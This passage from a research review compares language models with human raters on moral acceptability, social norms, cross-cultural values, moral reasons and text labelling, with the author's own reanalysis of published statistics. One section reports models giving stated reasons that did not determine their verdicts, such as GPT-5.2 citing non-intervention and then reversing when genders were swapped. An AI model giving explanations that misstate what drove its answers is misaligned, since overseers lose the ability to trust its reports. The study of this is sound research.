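| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

People's ratings shifted by 2.20 points on average. GPT-4o-mini did almost no better with the new wording than without it, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse. Llama's and Centaur's ratings did change with the wording, but not in the same way as people's. The correlation between each of these two models' old and new ratings did not differ significantly from people's after correction for the number of tests, but separate regression lines for people and for each model fit the ratings better than a shared line. Centaur's training on human answers gave it no clear advantage over plain Llama.

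Schröder and colleagues conclude that psychologists should not use language models as participants. They don't report how well a single person matches the average, but their standard deviations allow an estimate. If raters' departures from the average are unrelated from one act to the next, a typical person's correlation with the average is about

r ≈ √(variance between acts / (variance between acts + variance among raters))

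For the original acts, the two variances are about 8.3 and 2.6, which gives 0.87. For the reworded acts, they are 1.6 and 5.1, which gives 0.49. People disagreed much more about the reworded acts, so a typical person matched the average less well. The 0.49 estimate would be somewhat higher if some raters rated every act more harshly than others did.

An upper limit on people's average error needs no such assumption, because the average distance from a mean can never exceed the standard deviation.

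| | Original acts | Reworded acts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the average, typical person | about 0.87 | about 0.5 |
| Correlation with the average, GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Mean absolute error, people | at most 1.6 | at most 2.2 |
| Mean absolute error, GPT-4o-mini | 0.9 | about 2.8 |

GPT-4o-mini was about as good as a typical person at ordering the reworded acts by acceptability, but clearly worse at rating how acceptable each one was. On the original acts, it did better than a typical person by correlation, and probably by error too.

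Even the result for ordering doesn't mean that the model could replace a sample of people. Individual raters differ from the average in different directions, so their differences largely cancel out in a group of nearly 200. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes all come from missing the change in meaning, and it gave nearly the same ratings each of the ten times the researchers asked, so averaging 200 of its ratings would not remove the error.

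### Memorised scenarios or careless reading

The original scenarios had been in print for years, so the models may have seen them in training. They could then give a familiar sentence its usual verdict even after one word has changed. Schröder and colleagues favour the broader explanation that models generalise to text that looks similar, whether or not it means the same. If so, models would also overlook such a change in sentences that had never been published.

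The models evidently did not memorise people's ratings, since GPT-4o-mini gave −4.00 for executing a squad of surrendering troops, which people rated −2.49 on average. A model can also judge a scenario much as people do without having seen it before. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested models on 68 sentences about 17 acts, such as donating a kidney to a stranger or selling counterfeit cancer medication. They wrote four versions for each act, from correct to badly broken English. About 41 native English speakers rated how moral each sentence was, from −10 to +10, and a separate group rated the grammar.

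The correlation with people's moral ratings was 0.91 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.97 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.98 for Gemma 3 27B. These are small open-weight models, so a high correlation on clear-cut acts evidently doesn't require a powerful model. The acts again range from very immoral to very moral, and the 68 sentences describe only 17 acts, so they are weaker evidence than sentences about 68 separate acts would be.

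Cho and colleagues mainly examined whether models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, such as good grammar. Three open models did, although people's ratings of morality and grammar were unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). The detailed results show that these models gave lower grammar ratings when the act was wrong, while their moral ratings hardly varied with grammar. At one point the paper describes the effect the other way round, as bad grammar leading to worse moral ratings.

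| Correlation of the model's grammar ratings with | People's grammar ratings | People's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Qwen gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a flawless sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water projects. Morality did not influence the closed models' grammar ratings in this way, but it did influence some of those models' price ratings. When sentences mentioned a watch or a clock in the background, the price ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano correlated at 0.46 with how moral the act was and at 0.60 with the object's real price. This is mostly reassuring for a study of acceptability, because the moral ratings were not distorted in this way. It is a bigger concern for researchers who collect several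 kinds of rating from the same model.

Cho and colleagues' result doesn't rebut the rewording experiment, because the two studies test opposite abilities. A model should ignore broken grammar that leaves the act the same, but it should notice the difference between "shame" and "shave", which are one letter apart and describe different acts. A model that paid little attention to small differences in wording would pass the grammar test and fail the other.

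Researchers could test whether memory or careless reading explains the errors by writing new pairs of scenarios with the same kind of one-word change. If models responded to the changes in new pairs but not in published ones, memory would be the better explanation. Researchers should also repeat the test with newer models, since GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 are well behind the best models of 2026.

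A model's agreement with people on a basic scenario is also weak evidence of how it will respond when the details change. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares people's and models' judgments of moral scenarios, and how those judgments shift under three kinds of variation in context. One small open model followed people's shifts in judgment well, although it matched their judgments poorly on the basic scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B followed people on one kind of variation but diverged strongly from them on another.

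### Everyday manners

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. A sample of 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then scored individual people and models on the same scenarios by how far each was from the average rating.

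| | People further from the average than the model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.0% |

Rounding GPT-4.5's answers to whole numbers, the only answers people could give, made little difference, and it still beat 553 of the 555 people. GPT-5's estimates correlated more closely with the average ratings, explaining 91% of the variation to GPT-4.5's 89%, but GPT-4.5 did better against individual people.

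However, the researchers asked the models to estimate the average rating, while people gave their own opinion. As with Schwartz values in social media posts, scoring answers against an average favours whoever aims for the middle. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is itself a report on a shared norm. That is plausible for belching in an elevator, but less so for acts on which people know they disagree with their neighbours. The researchers could test how much the instructions matter by asking some people to predict the average too.

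The models also made similar mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, perhaps because people were thinking of prayer books. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. Averaging several models would probably leave many of these errors in place.

Newer models have also done well when scored against individual verdicts instead of an average. In Omar and colleagues' test on Scruples, verdicts on real-life anecdotes agreed more when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person in three. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that the best models match the human majority on 88% to 89% of simpler right-or-wrong labels, though often for different reasons.

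### Other countries

Researchers have used two surveys to test whether language models can reproduce differences in moral views between countries. In the World Values Survey, people in 55 countries rate how justifiable 19 behaviours are, including divorce, bribery and suicide. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, people in 39 countries said whether eight behaviours are morally acceptable. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) converted each country's average answers to a scale from −1 to 1 and compared them with models' scores for the same country and topic.

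OpenAI's models gave their ratings as numbers. Each open model was instead scored by how much more probability it assigned to a sentence such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" than to the same sentence with "never". The two methods don't give comparable scores, so the near-zero and negative correlations of many open models may reflect the method more than the models' knowledge.

Later that year, *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models on the same surveys. It had each model recall the country's norms, reason step by step and then give a number, and averaged the numbers from five attempts. Some models appear in both studies.

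| Correlation with survey averages | World Values Survey, earlier study | World Values Survey, *EvalMORAAL* | Pew, earlier study | Pew, *EvalMORAAL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | 0.75 | −0.04 | 0.88 |

The highest World Values Survey correlation in the later study was 0.90, for Claude 3 Opus. Asking for reasoning and averaging the answers probably explains part of the improvement, but not all of it. Llama's correlation on the same survey rose from 0.04 to 0.66, even though both studies used sentence probabilities for it. The later study also reports probability-based scores for GPT-4o, although according to the earlier one, OpenAI's interface did not provide the necessary figures. Until somebody explains these differences, the exact correlations deserve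 little weight.

A model can also reach a high correlation here without much information about how cultures differ. Both studies pool all countries and topics, and people nearly everywhere condemn theft more than divorce. A model could therefore do well by giving theft one score in every country and divorce a higher one. The better test is whether a model ranks the countries correctly on a single topic.

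Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues found the largest errors for political violence, suicide and stealing, and suggest that violence and extreme norms are hard for models. The scale may partly explain these errors. If people almost everywhere call an act unjustifiable, the survey score is close to −1, and a model whose scores stay near the middle of the scale will be off by almost a full point. The same model would look accurate on the death penalty, where opinion is more divided.

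In *EvalMORAAL*, models agreed with people less outside the West, with an average correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.82 for Western regions. The correlation was lowest for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Correlations can be lower where people condemn most of the listed behaviours, because there is less variation to predict, but a study that measured distance instead found much the same pattern.

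Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, reports on that study, in which Aliah Zewail and colleagues had GPT, Llama and Gemini models estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on the six moral foundations. They compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people. The questionnaire covers general moral concerns, not particular acts. The models overestimated these concerns in countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimated them in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Using local languages did not remove the bias, which the researchers checked with 4,666 more people in nine countries.

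None of these comparisons includes a human baseline. Mohammad Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, points out that people are also bad at judging other groups' moral values, so an American asked to guess the average answer in Morocco might do worse than GPT-4o. A Moroccan would be a more relevant comparison for a researcher thinking of replacing Moroccan participants with a model.

Comparisons with individual non-Western raters are rare. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* includes a runaway trolley dilemma that Persian-speaking students had answered in earlier research. Of the students, 39.2% would do nothing, 34% would flip a switch to divert the trolley and 26.9% would push a man in front of it. ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch. Each model therefore agreed with only 34% of the students, but the students were so divided that two picked at random would agree about as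 often.

The good results on acceptability therefore come mainly from English-language material and, where the studies describe their raters, from Americans or native English speakers. They cover clear-cut acts and everyday manners, and the studies usually compare models with a group's average rating. To measure agreement with other populations, researchers would need to score models and individual respondents on the same survey questions, and the World Values Survey already has the individual answers.

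## Same verdict, different reasons

Two people may condemn the same lie for different reasons, one because it hurt somebody and the other because it broke a promise. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and colleagues collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on the same cases. They concluded that models often reach the same verdict as people but give different moral reasons for it.

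The cases come from ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They wanted to know whether models could predict widely shared moral judgments, so they aimed for clear-cut scenarios and dropped those on which annotators disagreed. High agreement on verdicts is therefore partly a result of this selection. Machidon and colleagues took 100 cases from each of five domains, keeping those where the answer seemed to depend on a moral consideration rather than on a fact or a telltale word.

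| Domain | Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Is the act wrong? | If so, any of ten moral principles |
| Deontology (duties) | Is the excuse for not doing something reasonable? | Impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong; for moral cases, also any of the ten principles |
| Justice | Is the expectation or treatment reasonable? | Deserved, not deserved, partial, not partial, or other |
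| Utilitarianism | Which of two options is better? | Own words, not analysed |
| Virtue ethics | Does the person show a given trait? | Own words, not analysed |

The ten principles are avoiding harm, honesty, keeping promises, justice, making amends, doing good, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respectfulness. Three people from a pool of five, all with a broadly Central European background, judged each case. The seven models had the same choices. Three were commercial models and four were open models from Google's Gemma family, including two GaMS models adapted for Slovene.

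### The verdicts

The table shows the percentage of cases on which each model matched the majority of the three people.

| | All | Commonsense | Deontology | Justice | Utilitarianism | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 82.0 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 85.0 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 91.9 | 84.0 |
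| Gemma 27B | 85.9 | 92.0 | 88.8 | 73.0 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| GaMS 27B | 80.0 | 88.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| GaMS 12B | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 12B | 78.5 | 91.0 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 50.5 | 88.0 |

Most models were relatively weak on justice, though the three commercial ones averaged 85% on both justice and virtue. With about 100 cases per domain, a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference.

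People agreed with each other on 88.1% of verdicts. Claude agreed with the majority of three people on 88.9%, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The published numbers give only a rough estimate of Claude's agreement with individual people. With three people and two possible answers, every case is either unanimous or split two to one, and pairwise agreement of 88.1% means that about 82% of cases were unanimous. A mistake by Claude contradicts all three people on a unanimous case but only two on a split one, so its agreement with individuals could be anywhere from 83% to 90%, depending on where its mistakes fell. To reach 88.1%, Claude would have to match about 96% of the unanimous verdicts and no more than 57% of the split ones. That is possible, so Claude came close to agreeing with people as often as they agreed with each other, and may have done so.

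The kappas seem to favour the models more clearly, at 0.849 to 0.857 for the commercial models against the majority and 0.755 among people. Turning the kappa formula around gives the chance agreement behind each figure:

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

Chance agreement is about 0.51 for people but only 0.22 for the models. When two annotators choose between two answers and agree 89% of the time, chance agreement can't be lower than about 0.49. The researchers therefore probably pooled the labels from different domains when they scored the models, which treats "option A" as a possible random guess even when the question is about an excuse. Chance agreement would be 0.22, for example, if three domains shared one evenly used pair of labels and the other two each had their own. If Claude's kappa were calculated with the chance agreement for people, it would be 0.77, barely above theirs.

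### The reasons

The researchers measured overlap on the ten principles with the Jaccard score (shared choices divided by all distinct choices). They used raw agreement for reasons with a single answer.

| | Commonsense principles (Jaccard) | Deontology principles (Jaccard) | Deontology, main reason | Justice, main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 0.420 | 0.265 | 0.632 | 0.727 |
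| People with models | 0.350 | 0.235 | 0.537 | 0.648 |
| Commercial models with each other | 0.687 | 0.478 | 0.767 | 0.760 |
| Open models with each other | 0.566 | 0.297 | 0.522 | 0.573 |

The reasons given by models and people had an overlap of 0.235, but people reached only 0.265 with each other, so the raw figure makes the models' shortfall look much larger than it is. In all four columns, the overlap between models and people was 83% to 89% of the overlap among people. The figures for models and people include the open models, so the commercial ones may have come closer. Correcting for chance widens the gap somewhat. For justice, the published shares of each answer imply a kappa of roughly 0.53 among people and 0.41 between people and models.

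The commercial models agreed with each other far more than people did. A researcher who asks all three models for reasons will therefore get less varied answers than one who asks three people.

Deontology provides the clearest case of people and models reaching the same verdict for different reasons. In one example, a driver claims not to owe a toll because the car is stolen. All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the domain, "irrelevant" was people's most common answer, at 37.9%, whereas "morally wrong" made up 57.0% of the commercial models' answers and 55.8% of the open models'. Machidon and colleagues think the models respond to how bad the whole situation sounds rather than to the narrower question of whether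 the excuse cancels the duty.

Both labels fit the toll booth, though, and annotators could pick only one. Five people working on the same project may have settled on a convention that the written instructions didn't convey. This explanation works less well for another case, in which somebody says the dog doesn't need a walk because it had one yesterday. All three annotators chose "irrelevant", while several models chose "morally wrong" although the excuse mentions no wrongdoing.

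The models also favoured different principles from people. In commonsense cases, respectfulness made up 25.7% of the commercial models' choices and 18.4% of people's, while people more often cited honesty and promises. In deontology, people cited keeping promises most often, at 26.9%, while the models cited it much less and cited harm, respectfulness and justice instead. Part of this difference may come from the design. Annotators named principles only for excuses they had treated as a moral matter, and the models treated more excuses that way, so the two sets of principles partly describe different cases.

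Avoiding harm was the most common commonsense principle among people and models alike, but it made up a smaller share of the commercial models' choices (34.7%) than of people's (41.3%). The models may have marked harm just as often, because its share also depends on how many other principles were chosen. If a person marks only harm in ten cases and a model marks both harm and disrespect in the same ten, harm is 100% of the person's choices but 50% of the model's. The paper doesn't report how many principles each annotator chose per case.

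A more serious problem is that the overlap figures include cases where the verdicts differed. In justice, the reason nearly follows from the verdict, since a deserved expectation is usually reasonable. One seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation for selling him a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable and deserved, while the commercial and Gemma models found it unreasonable. The commercial models chose "not deserved" in 46.0% of justice cases, against 37.3% for people, and some of that gap must come from different verdicts. The deontology results are better evidence for the paper's conclusion, because "irrelevant" and "morally wrong" are both normally reasons to reject the excuse.

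### Reasons without a fixed list

How many reasons models and people share also depends on how researchers ask for them. MoReBench is a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, compared two ways of testing models on 100 of these dilemmas. When three leading models discussed a dilemma freely, their answers earned 68% to 72% of the available score. When the same models listed the points a good analysis should cover, as the philosophers had, their lists included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. A model that leaves a consideration out of its answer may still produce it when asked for a full list.

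But the list test may be too easy. Four small models scored only 54% to 58% on their free answers, yet their lists covered 81% to 86%, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is also no human baseline for how much of one philosopher's list a second philosopher would cover.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons that people and models gave in their own words for verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. A classifier extracted the values from each reason, and the researchers grouped them into 60 kinds. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

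Some of that variety comes from the number of people involved. The human reasons for each dilemma came from 32 comments on average, while each model answered the same question repeatedly. A single commenter might also keep citing the same few values, but Russo and colleagues don't test this. The difference between people and models was smaller within a single dilemma, where normalised entropy averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. This measure of variety is 0 if every reason cites the same value and 1 if all values are equally common.

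### Whether the stated reason decided the answer

A model can also state a reason that had little to do with its verdict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by having other models predict how a model would answer a slightly altered question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. If the explanation describes what the model really went by, the predictions should improve. The researchers report the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects:

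gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from explanations is the percentage by which they reduce errors in predicting a model's answers, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 82% is a gain of 10%. Across 18 models, the overall gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Of the seven kinds of question, moral dilemmas had the lowest gain, at 6%. Part of the shortfall may be due to chance, because nobody can reliably predict a model that answers the same dilemma differently each time.

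In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so that principle can't have determined its first choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a related mismatch in some models, which justify their choices with more advanced moral reasoning than the choices reflect.

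People's explanations are not fully reliable either. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to reverse people's answers on a paper survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and they often argued for the opposite of what they had just marked. Machidon and colleagues therefore treat their categories as the reasons people and models give, not as the causes of the verdicts. The categories are enough to compare how people and models justify a judgment, but not to predict how a model will judge the next case.

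### What people and models think a whistleblower wants

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, looked at what motives people and models saw in someone else, instead of asking for reasons. In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either keeps silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, the authorities or a national newspaper. Participants rated the doctor's character and four possible motives from 1 to 6.

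The human ratings came from two samples in earlier research. In one, 125 people read a version in which the events had just happened in their own team. In the other, 742 people read a version in which they heard about the events some time later. Wu and Dreher gave both versions to five models and collected 200 responses from each model for each choice the doctor made in each version. They told the models to answer as Germans whose age, gender and student status resembled those of the human sample.

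The table shows how much higher the first version's ratings were when the doctor reported the fraud than when the doctor kept silent.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
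| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Harming others | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

Both people and models rated the doctor's character higher when the doctor reported the fraud. The models' average ratings for the doctor's four choices correlated with people's at 0.90 or more, but this correlation is across only four numbers and hides large differences. In three models, the gap between reporting and not reporting was almost twice as large as people's, or larger, while Llama rated going to the newspaper no better than staying silent.

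People and models differed more on motives. Every model judged a doctor who spoke up to be more motivated to help others, but people did not. People also judged the doctor to be more motivated to harm others, while the models mostly did not. The larger sample confirms the human results, with changes of about −0.08 for helping and +0.83 for harming.

Much of the difference comes from the case where the doctor goes to the press. In the first version, people rated the doctor's wish to harm others at 1.98 when the doctor went to the hospital and 3.68 when the doctor went to the press. The models' ratings in the press case ranged from 1.32 to 2.63. A researcher who used these models to study whistleblowing would get the ranking of the doctor's choices roughly right but miss most of people's suspicion of a doctor who goes to the press.

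People who saw a stronger wish to harm in the doctor rated the doctor's character lower. This link was significantly weaker in every model except Gemini. However, the models rarely gave high ratings for harm, so those ratings varied little, which would make a link harder to detect.

Like most studies of acceptability ratings, this one compares models with a group's average and doesn't score individual people. The published effect sizes imply that one person's motive ratings typically differed from the average by about 1.1 points. The models' average ratings were about as far off or slightly further, missing people's averages by 1.1 to 1.4 points. But the models mostly erred in the same direction as each other, rating the wish to help 1.13 points too high on average and the wish to harm 1.07 points too low, so collecting more responses from them would not remove the error.

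## Whether disagreement is the model's error or the text's ambiguity

A party manifesto says that people need a safety net only if somebody has turned the health system into a high-wire act and families may fall off. A reader could take this as a moral rebuke for putting families at risk, or as an ordinary policy complaint with a joke in it. If a model labels the sentence as moral and a person doesn't, either may be wrong, or the sentence and the instructions may allow both answers.

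### Fourteen political labelling tasks

The sentence comes from one of 14 published political science studies whose labelling Nakamura and colleagues repeated. They took one yes/no question and 100 random texts from each study. One question was whether a United Nations speech presents climate change as a security threat, and another was whether a World Bank loan condition concerns fiscal policy. Only the question about manifestos, which was whether a sentence uses moral rhetoric, is close to the labels that moral psychologists use, and it doesn't cover which moral foundation the sentence expresses.

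The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 models labelled every text. The models ranged from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). GPT-5.5 had drafted the shared codebooks from the published articles, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
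|---|---|---|
| People with people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with people, all except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models seem to score slightly below people in the left column and above them in the right, but this is partly an artefact of sorting the tasks by people's own alpha, which depends partly on luck when there are only 100 texts. This puts people's lucky results in one column and their unlucky ones in the other. Over all 14 tasks, people's alpha averaged 0.45, and each of the 12 models must have averaged between 0.38 and 0.54. Most recent models therefore matched or nearly matched these three people.

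The three students gave the same answer on moral rhetoric 85% of the time, with an alpha of 0.46. They agreed on whether a parliamentary speech was emotive 53% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The researchers also recruited 165 American crowdworkers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task. Half were the texts the models agreed on most, and half were the texts they agreed on least. The models' alpha with the students averaged 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the crowdworkers, and was higher on 11 of the 14 tasks. On moral rhetoric, it was 0.40 for the models and 0.32 for the crowdworkers. Half of the crowdworkers finished the whole survey in under 13 minutes, so they had little chance to learn the codebook.

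### Texts that divide everyone

If ambiguity causes much of the disagreement, models should match people less often on texts that people label differently from each other. To test this, Nakamura and colleagues compared the models' labels with one student's, separating texts on which the other two students agreed from those on which they disagreed. When the two agreed, the average model matched the third student on 89% of texts in the tasks with higher agreement and 81% in the others. When they disagreed, it matched the third student on only 66% and 65%, respectively.

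When there are only two possible answers and a student's two colleagues disagree, the student must agree with one of them and so is always in the majority. The models therefore sided with the majority on about two thirds of the texts that split the students. A fourth person would side with the majority equally often if two in three readers favoured that answer.

Ambiguity doesn't explain all the disagreement, though. The published figures imply, very roughly, that the average model contradicted the students on 7% to 10% of the texts where all three students agreed. The students agreed on 1,005 of the 1,400 texts, so these contradictions account for between a third and a half of the cases in which a model departed from the majority.

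Subject specialists might settle how to label texts that students disagree on. For the climate and World Bank tasks, five outside specialists labelled the same 20 texts per task as the crowdworkers.

| Agreement within each group | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Models | 99% | 57% |
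| Crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |

The way the researchers chose the texts explains the models' drop but not the specialists'. With two possible answers, 60% is not far above guessing, so expertise helped little with these texts. The evidence is limited because each column covers only ten texts per task and the climate task had just two specialists.

Disagreement can also come from vague instructions. In one task, students and models judged whether a memo to American leaders during a Cold War crisis was mainly about the opponent's politics. After the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and examples, the students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, while Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

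The students had labelled the same memos before, and one of the three had written the new codebook, so their improvement may come partly from practice. The crowdworkers are a cleaner test because each saw only one version. Their alpha with each other rose from 0.05 to 0.36. But higher agreement doesn't guarantee better labels, because a rule that every unclear text counts as "no" would also raise it.

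A researcher with only one model can sometimes find ambiguous texts by running it repeatedly. Over ten runs, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the students and 11% of the others. The two Gemma 3 models rarely changed their answers on either kind, so a model's consistency doesn't show that a text is clear.

### How far this carries over to moral labels

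Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more than the three students did. Matching the students therefore doesn't imply matching trained moral coders, such as those who labelled the Reddit corpus. The students were also testing their own hypotheses, although in three of the studies they disagreed with the original annotators no more than with each other.

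The yes/no format is a smaller problem, since researchers often ask about each moral foundation separately. Nakamura and colleagues also tried one task with three categories and one with 12, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 still did about as well as people. But every text had a single answer, whereas a moral text can express several foundations. Rare labels are harder to study this way because a sample of 100 Reddit comments would contain only about two expressing purity under the majority rule.

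### Telling ambiguity from a model's habits

Ambiguity and model bias produce different patterns of disagreement. Suppose a model and one coder label 1,000 comments for loyalty and differ on 80. If ambiguous comments explain the disagreements, the model should add a label the coder left out about as often as it omits one the coder applied, roughly 40 times each. If it adds the label 65 times and omits it 15 times, it applies the label more readily than the coder does.

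The model has to be compared with individual coders, because combining their labels can make an unbiased model look biased. If any reader has a 30% chance of marking each of a set of borderline comments, three coders will produce a majority label on 22% of them and at least one mark on 66%. A fourth reader with the same habits will mark 30%, and so will seem to over-label under the majority rule and under-label under the any-mark rule, as o4-mini did on Reddit.

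Annotators also differ in their labelling habits. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) shows a tweet from the Twitter corpus that four annotators labelled differently, and describes a classifier with an extra layer that learns how each annotator's reading departs from the shared one. Researchers should therefore compare a model's labelling rate with the range of rates among human annotators. In the German study of moralizations, the models marked far more texts than even the experienced annotators did, which is hard to explain by ambiguity alone.

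Nakamura and colleagues' evidence that models and people struggle with the same texts cannot rule out such a bias. They measured how divided the models were on a text by

2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of models answering yes. The result is the same whether 20% or 80% of the models say yes, so it contains no information about direction.

Disagreements over moral labels often look more like systematic model errors than ambiguity in the text. On Reddit, the models' false alarm rates were almost three times the coders'. In the Russian texts, the models mistook some values for others but not the reverse, and this pattern remained when two people had independently agreed on the label.

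A consistent difference between the model and the coders still doesn't show which is right, because the coders may all be too strict. To find out, researchers could extend Skorski and Landowska's expert check. They could mix texts that only the model had marked with texts that only people had marked, then ask new readers to label them without knowing whether the model or people had marked each one.

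### Two models and the morals of stories

The choice of model can decide what a study finds. For a comparison across 14 languages, Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, had people read plot summaries of novels and write a short moral for each. They collected 588 of these, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 392 more for the same stories. The same two models then marked which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. (An appendix names OpenAI's o4-mini as a labeller instead of GPT-4o.)

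| Morals in which the labeller found no value | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| Written by models | 2.6% | 0.1% |

A researcher would conclude from GPT-4o's labels that more than a third of people's morals fall outside Schwartz's scheme, but from Gemini's labels that almost all of them fit. The two models gave the same yes/no answer 85.3% of the time, so they differed on an average of about one and a half of the ten values for each moral.

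Gemini assigned values more often regardless of who had written the moral, so the difference is at least partly one of labelling habit. But such habits affect the labels more when the text is ambiguous. Wu and Piper found that the labellers often differed on borderline morals that could suggest several values. Someone might see security, tradition or no value at all in a saying like "Fate always finds you". A strict labeller and a generous one will disagree about a saying like this, even though they agree on an explicit call for justice.

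Other results depended less on the labeller. Both labellers ranked the values in a similar order of frequency (a rank correlation of 0.87), and both found values more often in the models' morals than in people's. But the difference between people and models in the share of morals without any value was 33 percentage points with one labeller and less than five with the other. The labellers had also written the models' morals, and may detect values more easily in prose like their own. Without labels from people, nobody can tell which labeller was closer to how readers understand the morals.

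### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

Social scientists usually label texts in order to compare groups, for instance to see whether one forum appeals to loyalty more than another. If a share p of a forum's comments express loyalty, and an annotator misses a share m of those and wrongly marks a share f of the rest, the annotator will report

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

When the error rates are the same in both forums, the reported difference between the forums is the true difference multiplied by (1 − m − f). The next table uses Skorski and Landowska's average estimates for Reddit, which were miss rates of 15% for models and 50% for coders, and false-alarm rates of 17% for models and 6% for coders.

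| Share of comments expressing loyalty | Forum A | Forum B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 points |
| Reported by the average model | 20.4% | 23.8% | 3.4 points |
| Reported by the average coder | 8.2% | 10.4% | 2.2 points |

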